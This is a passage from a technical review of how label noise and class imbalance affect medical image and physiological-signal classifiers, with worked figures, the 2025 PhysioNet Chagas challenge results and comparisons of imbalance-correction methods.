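| 40% | 45.4% | 53.6% |

Symmetric noise did more damage at every rate, although it is the kind that should leave the best decision unchanged. Class sizes explain much of the difference. The smallest class has 239 images. If 40% of the labels in the collection change at random, about 143 of these images keep their label and roughly 1,430 images from other classes receive it, so about nine out of ten labels for that class are wrong. Asymmetric noise moved images only between similar classes, such as from melanoma to mole, so most rare classes received far fewer mislabeled images.

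The first 10% of symmetric noise lowered performance by ten points, and the next 30% lowered it by another thirteen, so developers can't assume that a small noise rate does little harm. The errors were added artificially to a collection whose original labels were already imperfect, so the true noise rates were somewhat higher.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, ran a similar test on abdominal CT scans with labels for 30 findings. A language model extracted the labels from the reports, and the researchers reversed a share of them at random before training an image network.

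| Labels reversed | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.856 |
| 20% | 0.795 |
| 40% | 0.529 |
| 60% | 0.416 |
| 80% | 0.201 |
| 100% | 0.135 |

The second half of the table nearly mirrors the first. Reversing all the labels gives an AUROC of 0.135, close to 1 − 0.856, because the network has learned the opposite of each finding. The formula predicts this, since 1 − a − b becomes negative above 50% noise, which reverses the ranking.

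The formula predicts that the ranking should survive 40% noise, but the network was barely better than chance, probably because it had too little data. For a finding present in 2% of scans, randomly reversing 40% of the labels makes 97% of the positive labels false. An unlimited supply of scans would still reveal the difference between the two groups, but about 25,000 scans were evidently too few.

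Randomly reversing labels at such rates is much harsher than the errors in real reports, so the researchers also tested a more realistic error. The language model had marked many findings as uncertain or not mentioned, and the original training left these out. AUROC fell only from 0.856 to 0.828 when the researchers counted all of them as negative, but it fell to 0.785 when they counted all of them as positive. Counting them as negative is usually right because many findings that a report doesn't mention are absent. Its errors add a few diseased scans to a very large negative class, whereas counting them as positive fills the small positive class with healthy patients.

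## Evidence from heart, brain and other physiological signals

Class imbalance and label noise affect physiological signals much as they affect images, but the length of the recordings adds a difficulty. A heart monitor or an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can run for days, but a network usually takes in only a few seconds at a time. Developers therefore cut each recording into short windows and train on those, which produces a huge number of examples from few patients. If every window inherits the diagnosis given to the whole recording, thousands of windows that show no sign of the condition can be mislabeled, even when the diagnosis is correct.

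### Cutting recordings into windows

Suppose a patient wears a heart monitor for 24 hours and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, during one of those hours. A cardiologist correctly labels the recording "atrial fibrillation". Cutting it into ten-second windows that each inherit this label gives 8,640 examples, of which 8,280 (96%) are mislabeled. Recordings from healthy patients produce no such errors, so the noise is asymmetric and affects only examples labeled as the rarer class.

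Training on short pieces of a standard ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG) can introduce label noise. In *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms*, Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026) trained a network to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. They used random two-second pieces of each ECG and gave every piece the label of the whole recording. Some signs of the disease, such as a blocked conduction pathway, change nearly every heartbeat and are visible in two seconds, but others, such as occasional extra beats, may fall outside the piece. For new patients, the researchers averaged the predictions for ten overlapping pieces, which helps at prediction time but doesn't correct the training labels.

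If an expert marks where each event begins and ends, most windows get the right label, but the boundaries are uncertain. If two readers differ by ten seconds on both the start and the end of a seizure, they disagree on about two of the six ten-second windows in a one-minute seizure, and about two of 60 in a ten-minute seizure. Short events therefore have the noisiest labels, and also supply the fewest windows. Sleep recordings have a similar problem, because experts assign one stage to each 30 seconds and a sleeper can change stage halfway through.

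Sometimes the diagnosis is ambiguous. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) examines methods that keep several plausible diagnoses for one ECG and assume only that one of them is correct.

Windows from one person also resemble each other, so it is especially important to put all of a patient's data in either the training set or the test set. A dataset might contain 100,000 heartbeats from 100 patients, including 1,000 of a rare abnormal type, 900 of which come from three people. If developers divide the beats at random, hundreds of abnormal beats from those three people go into the training set and the rest go into the test set. The network can learn how abnormal beats look in these three people and detect, say, 95% of the rare beats in the test set. In new patients it might detect only 30%. Overall accuracy would differ by less than one percentage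 point between the test set and the new patients.

Splitting the data by patient would expose the failure. But the measured sensitivity would then depend heavily on which set the three patients were assigned to, so developers should report how many patients supplied the rare beats.

### False alarms per day

A seizure detector that classifies ten-second windows makes 8,640 decisions a day. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. If the patient has a single one-minute seizure that day and the detector flags five of its six windows, only about one alarm in 18 is real. Reducing the false alarms to one a day would require a false-positive rate of about 0.012%.

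A specificity of 99% would be excellent for a test that a patient takes once, but it is too low for a seizure detector that runs all day. At that specificity, a detector that classifies 10-second windows gives about 86 false alarms a day, while one that classifies 30-second windows gives about 29. Reporting false alarms per day beside the share of seizures detected lets hospitals compare detectors and estimate the work that each would cause.

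Counting alarms requires a rule for joining consecutive positive windows. Ten minutes of chewing could trigger 60 windows in a row, which a nurse would experience as one alarm. Developers can also require two consecutive positive windows to sound the alarm. If errors in neighbouring windows were independent, this would reduce 86 false alarms a day to about one. But whatever disturbed the first window often continues into the second, so the real reduction is smaller.

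### An experiment with pulse recordings

A photoplethysmogram (PPG) measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, as hospital finger clips and many smartwatches do. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* tested how label errors affect models that classify 30-second PPG recordings as clean enough to use or not.

Five annotators labelled about 78,000 recordings from 3,764 intensive-care patients. They had agreed well on a trial set of 100 recordings (kappa 0.87). The researchers discarded recordings that the annotators were unsure about, and about 30% of the rest were bad. They then flipped between 10% and 50% of the training labels, either at random or in one class only, and left the test labels unchanged.

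They compared two neural networks, one using the raw signal and the other an image of it, with two older methods that use expert-designed measurements: a support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table shows the accuracy of all four methods.

| Flipped labels | Network, raw signal | Network, picture | SVM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 96.8% | 97.2% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
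| 50%, at random | 73.3% | 76.7% | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| 10% of good, to bad | 96.8% | 96.6% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| 50% of good, to bad | 85.4% | 92.1% | 77.2% | 83.1% |
| 10% of bad, to good | 97.1% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| 50% of bad, to good | 87.3% | 89.4% | 81.3% | 87.1% |

The networks performed better than the older methods, but the second row doesn't show that they can learn from labels with 50% random noise. Such labels are completely random and contain no information about recording quality. Calling every test recording good would give an accuracy of 70%, so 73% and 77% are close to what a program could get without learning anything. The small excess may be due to chance or to the validation set, which the researchers used to choose which version of each network to keep.

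Errors in the smaller class, the bad recordings, were more harmful. With 10,000 flipped labels, the raw-signal network lost about nine points more accuracy when bad recordings were labelled good than with the other two kinds of noise. Ten thousand labels are 42% of the bad recordings but only 18% of the good ones. The paper also suggests that mislabelled bad recordings blurred a very strict definition of "good". However, its statistical test found no significant difference between the two kinds of one-sided error across all noise levels.

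With 10% of the labels flipped, the raw-signal network still classified about 97% of recordings correctly, but its probabilities became much less reliable. Recordings with no disturbance received a wide range of probabilities of being good, so a hospital that used only high-probability recordings would have discarded many clean ones.

The test set was also weaker than it looks. Its 2,683 recordings came from only 13 patients, or about 206 each. A standard formula estimates how many independent recordings such a set is worth:

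effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of recordings, m is the number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make 2,683 recordings only as informative as about 125 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 97% would then be 92% to 99%, instead of 96.3% to 97.6%. Differences of one or two percentage points are therefore weak evidence that one network is better than another.

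### The 2025 Chagas challenge

The best recent test on signals is detecting Chagas disease from ECGs, using data in which the disease is rare, a large set of labels is doubtful and a small set is confirmed. Chagas disease is common in parts of Latin America, where insects spread it. Early treatment can prevent heart damage, but most infected people have few symptoms and blood tests are scarce. ECGs are cheap, so software that reads them could help decide who should get a blood test.

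Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG*, describe a competition on this task, the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge 2025, which attracted 111 teams. It used six collections of ECGs:

| Collection | Use | Recordings | Positive | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% (Brazil) | Training | 335,621 | 1.9% | Patient's own report |
| SaMi-Trop (Brazil) | Training | 1,631 | 100% | Blood tests |
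| PTB-XL (Germany) | Training | 21,779 | 0% | Assumed from location |
| REDS-II (Brazil) | Validation and test | 1,979 | 53% | Blood tests |
| SaMi-Trop 3 (Brazil) | Test | 3,854 | 28.5% | Blood tests |
| ELSA-Brasil (Brazil) | Test | 13,739 | 2.0% | Blood test |

The training data had about 8,100 positive recordings among 359,000, an imbalance ratio of about 43. The organisers hid the validation and test sets from the teams and ran the code that the teams submitted.

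According to the rules in PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, each program ranked the patients by risk. Because blood tests were in short supply, its score was the share of all infected patients who appeared in the top 5%. Random ranking scores 0.05. A perfect program would score 1, because only about 2% of patients in each test set were infected and all of them would fit in the top 5%. Only the ranking matters, so a program can give badly calibrated probabilities without losing points.

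### How reliable are patients' own reports?

*Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network* (Jidling, Gedon and colleagues, 2023) provides a direct check on self-reported labels. It uses data from the SaMi-Trop study, which recruited people who said they had Chagas disease and then tested their blood. Of the 2,054 participants analysed, 1,910 were infected, so 93% of the positive reports were right. The figure for CODE-15% could be lower, because people who join a study of their own disease may be surer of the diagnosis than those answering a question at a clinic.

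Negative labels are less trustworthy, because many infected people don't know they are infected. Jidling and colleagues cite detection rates below 10% in many countries. If half of the infected patients in CODE-15% were unaware of their infection, only about 2% of all labels would be wrong, but half of the infected patients would be labeled negative. The positive class is fairly clean but incomplete, whereas in many chest X-ray datasets false positives outnumber the true cases of a rare class.

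Contradictory labels within CODE-15% give a minimum number of errors. Stenhede and Ranjbar found 1,825 patients with both positive and negative recordings. The collection has only about 6,500 positive recordings, so more than a quarter of the patients with a positive label also have a negative one. Chronic infection usually begins in childhood and lasts for life, so one of the two labels must normally be wrong. Since most positive reports in SaMi-Trop were right, the error is probably more often in the negative label.

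People often learn of the infection only after it has affected the heart, so infected patients with normal-looking ECGs are the most likely to be labeled negative. The label noise therefore depends on the recording, and a network trained on these labels learns to detect heart damage instead of infection. The errors would do little harm if the patients unaware of their infection were a random half of the infected, because random errors within a class leave the ranking of patients unchanged.

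The blood-test labels aren't perfect either. Jidling and colleagues explain that a diagnosis requires positive results from two different tests, but ELSA-Brasil relied on one. If that test had a specificity of 99.5%, it would have produced about 67 false positives, nearly a quarter of the 280 patients the study counted as infected.

### Recognising the collection instead of the disease

Every SaMi-Trop recording is positive and every PTB-XL recording is negative, so a network can classify both collections correctly by learning to tell Brazilian recordings from German ones. It might need only the faint interference that mains electricity adds to an ECG, which is at 60 Hz in much of Brazil and 50 Hz in Germany.

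Reyna and colleagues trained a simple program to identify which of six collections a recording came from, using the strength of the signal at each frequency. The program distinguished the collections well. The frequencies near 60 and 120 Hz, where mains interference appears, were among the most useful.

In *Transformer–xLSTM Ensembles for ECG-based Chagas Disease Detection*, one of Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues' models had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out recordings from SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, compared with 0.86 on CODE-15%. They attribute the better result partly to reliable labels. But a network that had learned only to tell these two collections apart would also have an AUROC of 1.00, which casts doubt on the result.

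The organisers made this shortcut useless in the hidden sets by giving each collection the same share of infected patients. They did this by copying healthy recordings from REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 many times, adding slight noise and changing filters and sampling rates. The REDS-II test set grew from 560 original recordings (about 280 positive and 280 negative) to 13,720, so each healthy recording appears about 48 times.

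That makes the REDS-II score fragile, because a network can lose many points by giving high scores to a few unusual but healthy hearts. The top 5% contains 686 places, and if the copies of a recording get similar scores, about 14 healthy recordings could fill all of them.

### Results

Forty teams qualified for the ranking. The table shows the scores of some of them on the three test collections.

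| Place | Handling of labels and imbalance | REDS-II | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Softened self-reports; extra weight and sampling for positives | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| 2 | Softened self-reports; extra sampling for positives | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 0.283 |
| 3 | Labels adjusted for each patient; extra weight for positives | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.129 | 0.280 |
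| 5 | Only contradictory labels softened; ordinary loss | 0.389 | 0.325 | 0.093 | 0.269 |
| 7 | Noise-tolerant training; losses for rare classes | 0.339 | 0.247 | 0.164 | 0.250 |
| 10 (tied) | Doubtful examples removed | 0.282 | 0.308 | 0.125 | 0.238 |

The winner's mean score implies that about 13% of the patients it selected would be infected, so a clinic would need about eight blood tests to find one case, compared with 50 under random testing. The top two teams scored almost the same on two of the three collections, and nearly all of the winner's lead comes from the third, REDS-II, which has 280 healthy originals.

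Scores were much lower on ELSA-Brasil, a study of civil servants. In *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, an earlier paper on the competition, Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025) report median scores of 0.279 on the REDS-II validation data, 0.236 on SaMi-Trop 3 and 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. They consider ELSA-Brasil the closest match to a national screening campaign. The winner scored 0.125 there, which means it found 35 of the 280 infected patients, whereas random selection would find 14. A clinic using it would need about 20 blood tests to find each case.

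The 95% confidence interval for 35 of 280 runs from 9% to 17%, so the test can't separate most of the leading teams. The third team scored higher than the winner on ELSA-Brasil because it found one more patient.

The organisers attribute the drop to different ECG machines and to patients with fewer symptoms. Jidling's earlier study supports the second explanation. Its network, trained on the larger collection from which CODE-15% comes and on SaMi-Trop, had these AUROCs:

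| Test collection | Infected patients with heart disease from Chagas | AUROC, all infected patients | AUROC, those with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDS-II | 149 of 348 (43%) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 46 of 280 (16%) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

An AUROC for all infected patients averages over those with and without heart disease. In ELSA-Brasil, the overall AUROC was 0.59, and it was 0.77 for the 16% with heart disease. This implies an AUROC of about 0.55 for the rest, which is barely better than guessing. The network mainly detected heart disease that the infection had already caused, so it was least useful for the patients whom early treatment would help most.

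Wrong negative labels may be part of the cause, but perfect labels might not solve the problem, because an early infection may leave too little trace in an ECG. Comparing networks trained on self-reports with networks trained on an equally large set of blood-test labels would show how much the label errors matter, but the teams had no such set.

Jidling and colleagues chose a cut-off that gave a specificity of 90% on their validation data, but its specificity was only 76% on ELSA-Brasil. There it flagged about 3,200 uninfected people and about 100 infected ones, so only 3% of the people flagged were infected.

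### What the winning methods had in common

*Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer-based ECG Foundation Model* (Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning team's approach, which started with a network pretrained on 400,365 ECGs without any diagnoses. During pretraining, the network learned to reconstruct recordings that had three-quarters of their content hidden. Label errors can't affect this kind of pretraining because it uses no labels.

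They then used soft labels to train the network to detect Chagas disease. A self-reported positive counted as 0.8 and a self-reported negative as 0.2, while the labels from SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL stayed at 1 and 0. Each positive recording appeared five times as often as a negative one and had five times the weight in the loss, which gave it about 25 times the influence. They also added artificial mains hum to half of the training recordings to make the real hum a less useful clue.

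These additions raised the score on the hidden validation set from 0.395 to 0.445. The team made several changes between the two submissions, so the gain can't be credited to the soft labels or the correction for imbalance. On the public training data, the improvement was about half as large, which suggests that the added hum may have helped with unfamiliar recordings.

A possible drawback of using soft labels for only some collections is that the network could lower its loss by learning to tell the collections apart, since a healthy Brazilian in CODE-15% had a target of 0.2 and a German patient had a target of 0. Nicolson and colleagues, who finished second, also softened only the self-reported labels. They sampled positive recordings more often, so that these made up 5% of the training examples, and averaged five models pretrained on millions of unlabelled ECGs.

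In *Managing Label Uncertainty in the Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, the third team (González Vázquez, Chou and Hong) used more information about each patient. For patients with several reports, they set the label to the share that were positive. They also raised the label of supposedly healthy patients whose ECGs showed rhythm problems typical of Chagas disease. That could correct some false negatives, but not for infected patients whose ECGs look normal.

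Stenhede and Ranjbar came fifth with very little correction for label noise or class imbalance. They softened labels only for the 1,825 patients with contradictory reports and used ordinary cross-entropy, without extra weight for positives. They had pretrained their network to predict blood-test results, such as haemoglobin, from American ECGs. Their mean score was only 0.014 below the second team's, so good pretraining may have mattered as much as such corrections. The competition results can't separate these effects because the teams' networks differed in many other ways.

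Other results also give reason to doubt that soft labels explain the top three places. In *Transfer Learning and Soft Labels Enable Robust ECG-Based Detection of Chagas Disease*, Schots, Arends and colleagues also combined soft labels with a pretrained network, but they finished 27th with a mean score of 0.192. They scored 0.036 on ELSA-Brasil, slightly worse than random selection.

Chen, Yu and Wu, in *Foundation Model–Driven High-Confidence Electrocardiogram-Based Chagas Disease Detection*, trained only on examples whose labels a first network had confidently supported. This improved their cross-validation results and gave them a tie for tenth place. Cross-validation is a poor test of such a method, because most of the labels used for scoring are self-reported. Nicolson's team had the same problem when it tuned its label softening on held-out training data. Replacing copies of one model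 with a more varied group raised the team's internal score by 0.022, but its hidden validation score by only 0.004.

The seventh-placed team, Wang, Syversen and Ding (2025), had the best score on ELSA-Brasil. Their entry, described in *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG*, used a method that discourages the memorisation of wrong labels, losses designed for rare classes, and adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal a recording's source. It identified 46 infected patients, compared with the winner's 35. Removing information about the source is a sensible way to prepare for unfamiliar machines, but luck probably contributed to the best of 40 results on 280 patients. The entry described in *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization* also combined adversarial training with protection against label noise, and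 it came 34th.

The organisers also averaged the predictions of the ten best entries. The combination scored 0.146 on ELSA-Brasil, or 41 patients, but only 0.389 on REDS-II, where the winner scored 0.468. The organisers chose the ten entries by their scores on the same test data, so even the modest gain on ELSA-Brasil is probably somewhat overstated.

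## Correcting for rare classes during training

Most corrections for class imbalance shift a network's predictions towards the rare classes, usually making them somewhat less accurate for the common ones. They do little about the shortage of rare examples. Making up for that shortage takes more images, real or generated, or a network already trained on other data.

Most of the worked figures below use HAM10000, with its 6,705 ordinary moles, 1,113 melanomas and 115 dermatofibromas among 10,015 photographs.

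### Oversampling and undersampling

The easiest thing to change is how often each class appears during training, and Zhao, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem*, find that this remains a widely used remedy. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, cover the usual schemes with one formula. If class j has n_j images,

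share of draws from class j = n_j^q / Σ n_i^q

With q = 1, the classes appear in their natural proportions, and moles outnumber dermatofibromas 58 to 1. With q = 0, every class appears equally often. A common compromise, q = ½, makes the ratio 7.6 to 1.

Oversampling repeats the rare images. With q = 0, each dermatofibroma image appears in training 58 times as often as each mole image, and a large network can memorise 115 photographs. Flipping and rotating the copies helps a little, but they still show the same lesions. Undersampling leaves out common images instead. Cutting every class in HAM10000 to 115 images would keep 805 and discard 92% of the collection, and with it most of what the network could have learned about skin in general.

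Developers should split the data before they copy anything, so that copies of one photograph can't land in both the training and test sets.

The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) avoids exact copies by interpolating between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. This can work for tables of measurements, but Scholz, Erdur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imbalance-aware loss functions improve medical image classification* that blending two images this way rarely gives a sensible picture.

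The medical evidence for SMOTE is also weaker than it looks. *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* cites a study of gastric cancer surgery with 30 positive and 352 negative cases. A random forest trained on SMOTE data had an AUROC of 0.772, against 0.716 for logistic regression on the original data. Because both the model and the data differed, the gain can't be attributed to SMOTE. The review also lists accuracies above 99% for a related technique, but reports that such models lost 5% to 9% of their accuracy on data from other centres.

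### Class weights

Developers can leave the sampling alone and multiply each example's loss by a weight for its class:

weighted loss = −w × log p(recorded class)

The usual weight is inversely proportional to the number of images in the class, so a dermatofibroma image counts 58 times as much as a mole image. Averaged over many batches, this has the same effect as oversampling, but the gradient from a single batch can be much noisier because one rare image contributes a very large gradient. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* that large weights can make training unstable.

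Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, proposed gentler weights. They reason that the thousandth mole teaches a network less than the tenth, because it probably resembles one already in the collection. Suppose a class has N distinguishable appearances, and the images so far cover E of them. The next image then repeats an old appearance with probability E/N and adds a new one otherwise. Starting from one image and applying this rule n − 1 times gives the effective number of images:

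E_n = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1)/N

Each class gets a weight of 1/E_n. With β = 0 all the weights are equal, and as β approaches 1 they approach inverse frequency. For HAM10000 the formula gives:

| | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 | Inverse frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of moles | 100 | 999 | 4,886 | 6,705 |
| Effective number of dermatofibromas | 69 | 109 | 114 | 115 |
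| Weight of a melanoma (mole = 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Weight of a dermatofibroma (mole = 1) | 1.5 | 9.2 | 43 | 58 |

The choice of β matters a great deal, but nobody knows how many distinguishable moles there are, so in practice developers try several values. Cui and colleagues use one β for every class, which assumes that a varied cancer and a uniform harmless lump have the same number of distinct appearances.

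Class weights can also lose their effect as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the classifier early in training, but for most ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. Once a network fits every training image almost perfectly, there is hardly any loss left for the weights to multiply. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to limit memorisation, did not. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect faded. The effect of class weights therefore depends on when training stops.

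### Focal and asymmetric loss

Focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples, whatever their class. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for finding objects in photographs, where vast numbers of easy background regions overwhelm the few that contain an object. If p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded class,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

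With γ = 2, an easy example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, and a hard one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. This raises the ratio of the hard example's loss to the easy one's from 22 to nearly 1,800.

Focal loss weights examples by difficulty, which is a poor proxy for rarity. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) notes that common classes also contain many hard cases. Some rare findings, such as an azygos lobe on a chest film, are easy to classify. The examples with the highest loss are often mislabelled, so focal loss can concentrate training on incorrect labels.

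A chest film may have labels for 30 findings and show only two, which leaves 28 negative labels pulling against two positive ones. Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, treat the two kinds of label differently. *An Asymmetric Contrastive Loss for Handling Imbalanced Datasets* (2022) sets out their formula, in which p is now the predicted probability that the finding is present:

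loss for a positive label = −(1 − p)^γ₊ × log p

loss for a negative label = −(p′)^γ₋ × log(1 − p′), where p′ = max(p − m, 0)

With m = 0.05, a negative film adds nothing to the loss when its predicted probability is 5% or lower. If γ₋ is also set to 4, a negative film with a predicted probability of 30% contributes about 0.3% of its ordinary loss.

The shift m also matters when the predicted probability is high. Under cross-entropy, a negative label produces the largest gradient when the network is almost certain that the finding is present. With the shift, the gradient peaks at a probability of about 0.9 and then falls towards zero. This helps when reports leave findings out, because many of these "negatives" are really positives, but it also leaves confident false alarms uncorrected.

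### Larger margins for rare classes

A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The margin of an image is the gap between the logit of its true class and the highest other logit. A wide margin helps the network correctly classify new patients who look slightly different from the training cases, and a class with few training cases needs a wider margin.

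Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, work out how much more. Their bound on the error of two classes with margins γ₁ and γ₂ is proportional, leaving out smaller terms, to

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

Moving the boundary between the classes widens one margin by as much as it narrows the other. The sum is smallest when γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, which makes each margin proportional to 1/n^¼. The margin for dermatofibromas should then be 2.8 times as wide as the margin for moles. The LDAM loss enforces this by subtracting C/n^¼ from the logit of the correct class during training, so the network has to raise that logit further to reach the same loss. C is a constant to tune.

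Cao and colleagues found that weighting or resampling classes from the start of training produced worse features than doing neither. They therefore train without class weights first, then add them in a later stage with a lower learning rate.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment corrects for the class frequencies directly, and developers can apply it to a finished network without retraining anything. It follows from Bayes' rule. If π_y is the share of class y in the training set, plain training teaches the network to estimate

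P(y | image) = P(image | y) × π_y / P(image)

The factor π_y favours common classes. To treat all classes as equally likely beforehand, divide by it. P(image) is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which class comes first. The best answer is then the class with the largest P(y | image)/π_y. In logarithms, division becomes subtraction, and the rule is to choose the class with the largest

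logit − τ × log π_y

where τ = 1 gives the full correction. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, show that if the network's probabilities are right, no other rule has a higher balanced accuracy. LDAM has no such guarantee, even with unlimited data.

Suppose a training set is 90% moles, 9% melanomas and 1% dermatofibromas, and the network is unsure about one lesion.

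| | Mole | Melanoma | Dermatofibroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training set | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Network's probability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Log of that probability | −0.51 | −1.39 | −1.90 |
| Minus log of the share | +0.11 | +2.41 | +4.61 |
| Adjusted score | −0.41 | 1.02 | 2.71 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The answer changes from mole to dermatofibroma because the network gave dermatofibroma a probability of 15%, which is 15 times its share of the training set, and gave mole a probability below its share.

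Predicting "dermatofibroma" is right for balanced accuracy but bad for the patient, because the lesion has a 25% chance of being a melanoma. Changing τ doesn't help, because the prediction is "mole" below about 0.31 and "dermatofibroma" above it, and both are harmless. Frequency-based corrections treat the rarest class as the most important. Only a rule that accounts for how harmful each mistake is can prioritize the melanoma. The 0.81 is also not this patient's probability of having a dermatofibroma.

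The same correction can go into the loss. Ren and colleagues call their version balanced softmax:

loss = −log [n_y e^(logit of y) / Σ n_i e^(logit of i)]

Balanced softmax uses the class sizes during training but not when the network classifies new patients. In the three-class example, if a dermatofibroma photograph has three equal logits, the ordinary formula gives dermatofibroma a probability of ⅓, for a loss of 1.1. Balanced softmax gives it a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. For dermatofibroma to be as probable as "mole" in training, its logit has to be higher by log 90, or 4.5, and the network keeps that difference when the class sizes are removed.

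Both versions depend on assumptions that are hard to meet with small datasets. Adjusting a trained network requires well-calibrated probabilities, so Menon and colleagues advise tuning τ or calibrating first. The argument for the full correction also assumes unlimited data, as *Generalised Balanced Softmax* points out, but rare classes have few examples.

Combining corrections can overcorrect for class imbalance. Ren and colleagues show that using balanced softmax with class-balanced sampling can effectively weight each class by 1/n² instead of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples in the class. Each dermatofibroma would then get about 3,400 times the weight of a mole. Combinations are still common. One CXR-LT 2026 entry, described in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), used effective-number weights, margins and repeated sampling together.

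### Retraining the final layer

Most of a network turns an image into a list of features, and a small final layer turns the features into class scores. Kang and colleagues tested which part suffers from imbalance. Features learned from the natural, unbalanced data turned out to be the best, and adjusting the final layer alone was enough for good results on rare classes. Their method, classifier retraining (cRT), has three steps:

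1. Train the whole network on the data in their natural proportions. In their experiments this usually took 90 epochs.
2. Freeze everything except the final layer, and reset that layer to random values.
3. Train only the final layer, for 10 epochs, drawing every class equally often.

The frozen part never trains on the heavily repeated images, so it has less opportunity to memorise them. cRT also needs little extra compute, because the second round of training adjusts only a small part of the network.

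*Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (Li, Cheung and Lu, 2023) combines this with random shifts of the logits, in a method called GCL. The first stage subtracts a random amount from each class's score, scaled by log(n_max/n_j), where n_max is the size of the largest class and n_j is the size of class j. Moles get no shift. For dermatofibromas the scale is log 58, or 4.1, the same quantity that balanced softmax uses as a fixed offset. Because the shift changes at each training step, the network can't learn a single position for each of the few rare images. The second stage retrains the final layer with milder oversampling.

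### What the MONICA benchmark found

Each of these methods was published with experiments in which it performed best, often on everyday photographs. *MONICA* (2024) implements more than 30 methods in one program and tests them on 12 medical datasets, mostly with the same network and settings.

Their skin-lesion test uses eight classes, and they removed training images to create imbalance ratios of 100, 200 and 500. Their totals imply that the largest class has about 5,000 training images at every ratio, and the smallest has 50, 25 and 10 respectively. The test set has 100 images per class. The table shows accuracy on the two most common and three rarest classes at each ratio.

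| Method | Common, 100 | Rare, 100 | Common, 200 | Rare, 200 | Common, 500 | Rare, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.0% | 38.3% | 78.5% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 12.7% |
| Resampling | 69.5% | 49.3% | 76.0% | 36.3% | 78.5% | 19.7% |
| Class weights | 68.0% | 53.7% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 62.0% | 34.3% |
| Focal loss | 73.5% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 31.0% | 83.0% | 13.0% |
| Focal loss with effective-number weights | 71.0% | 52.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 59.5% | 43.3% |
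| LDAM | 78.5% | 41.7% | 81.5% | 31.0% | 76.5% | 19.3% |
| Balanced softmax | 62.5% | 61.0% | 77.0% | 55.0% | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| cRT | 74.5% | 55.7% | 81.0% | 39.7% | 63.5% | 28.0% |
| GCL | 57.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 46.0% |

Without correction for class imbalance, a model's accuracy on the rare classes falls by two thirds as the imbalance ratio rises from 100 to 500, while its accuracy on the common classes barely changes. Overall accuracy on ordinary patients would hardly reflect the drop.

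GCL recovers the most accuracy. At an imbalance ratio of 500, it raises rare-class accuracy from 13% to 46% and balanced accuracy over all eight classes from 42% to 54%. Focal loss and LDAM help little on their own. Class weights do help here, although their effect tends to fade as training continues, perhaps because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best on a balanced validation set.

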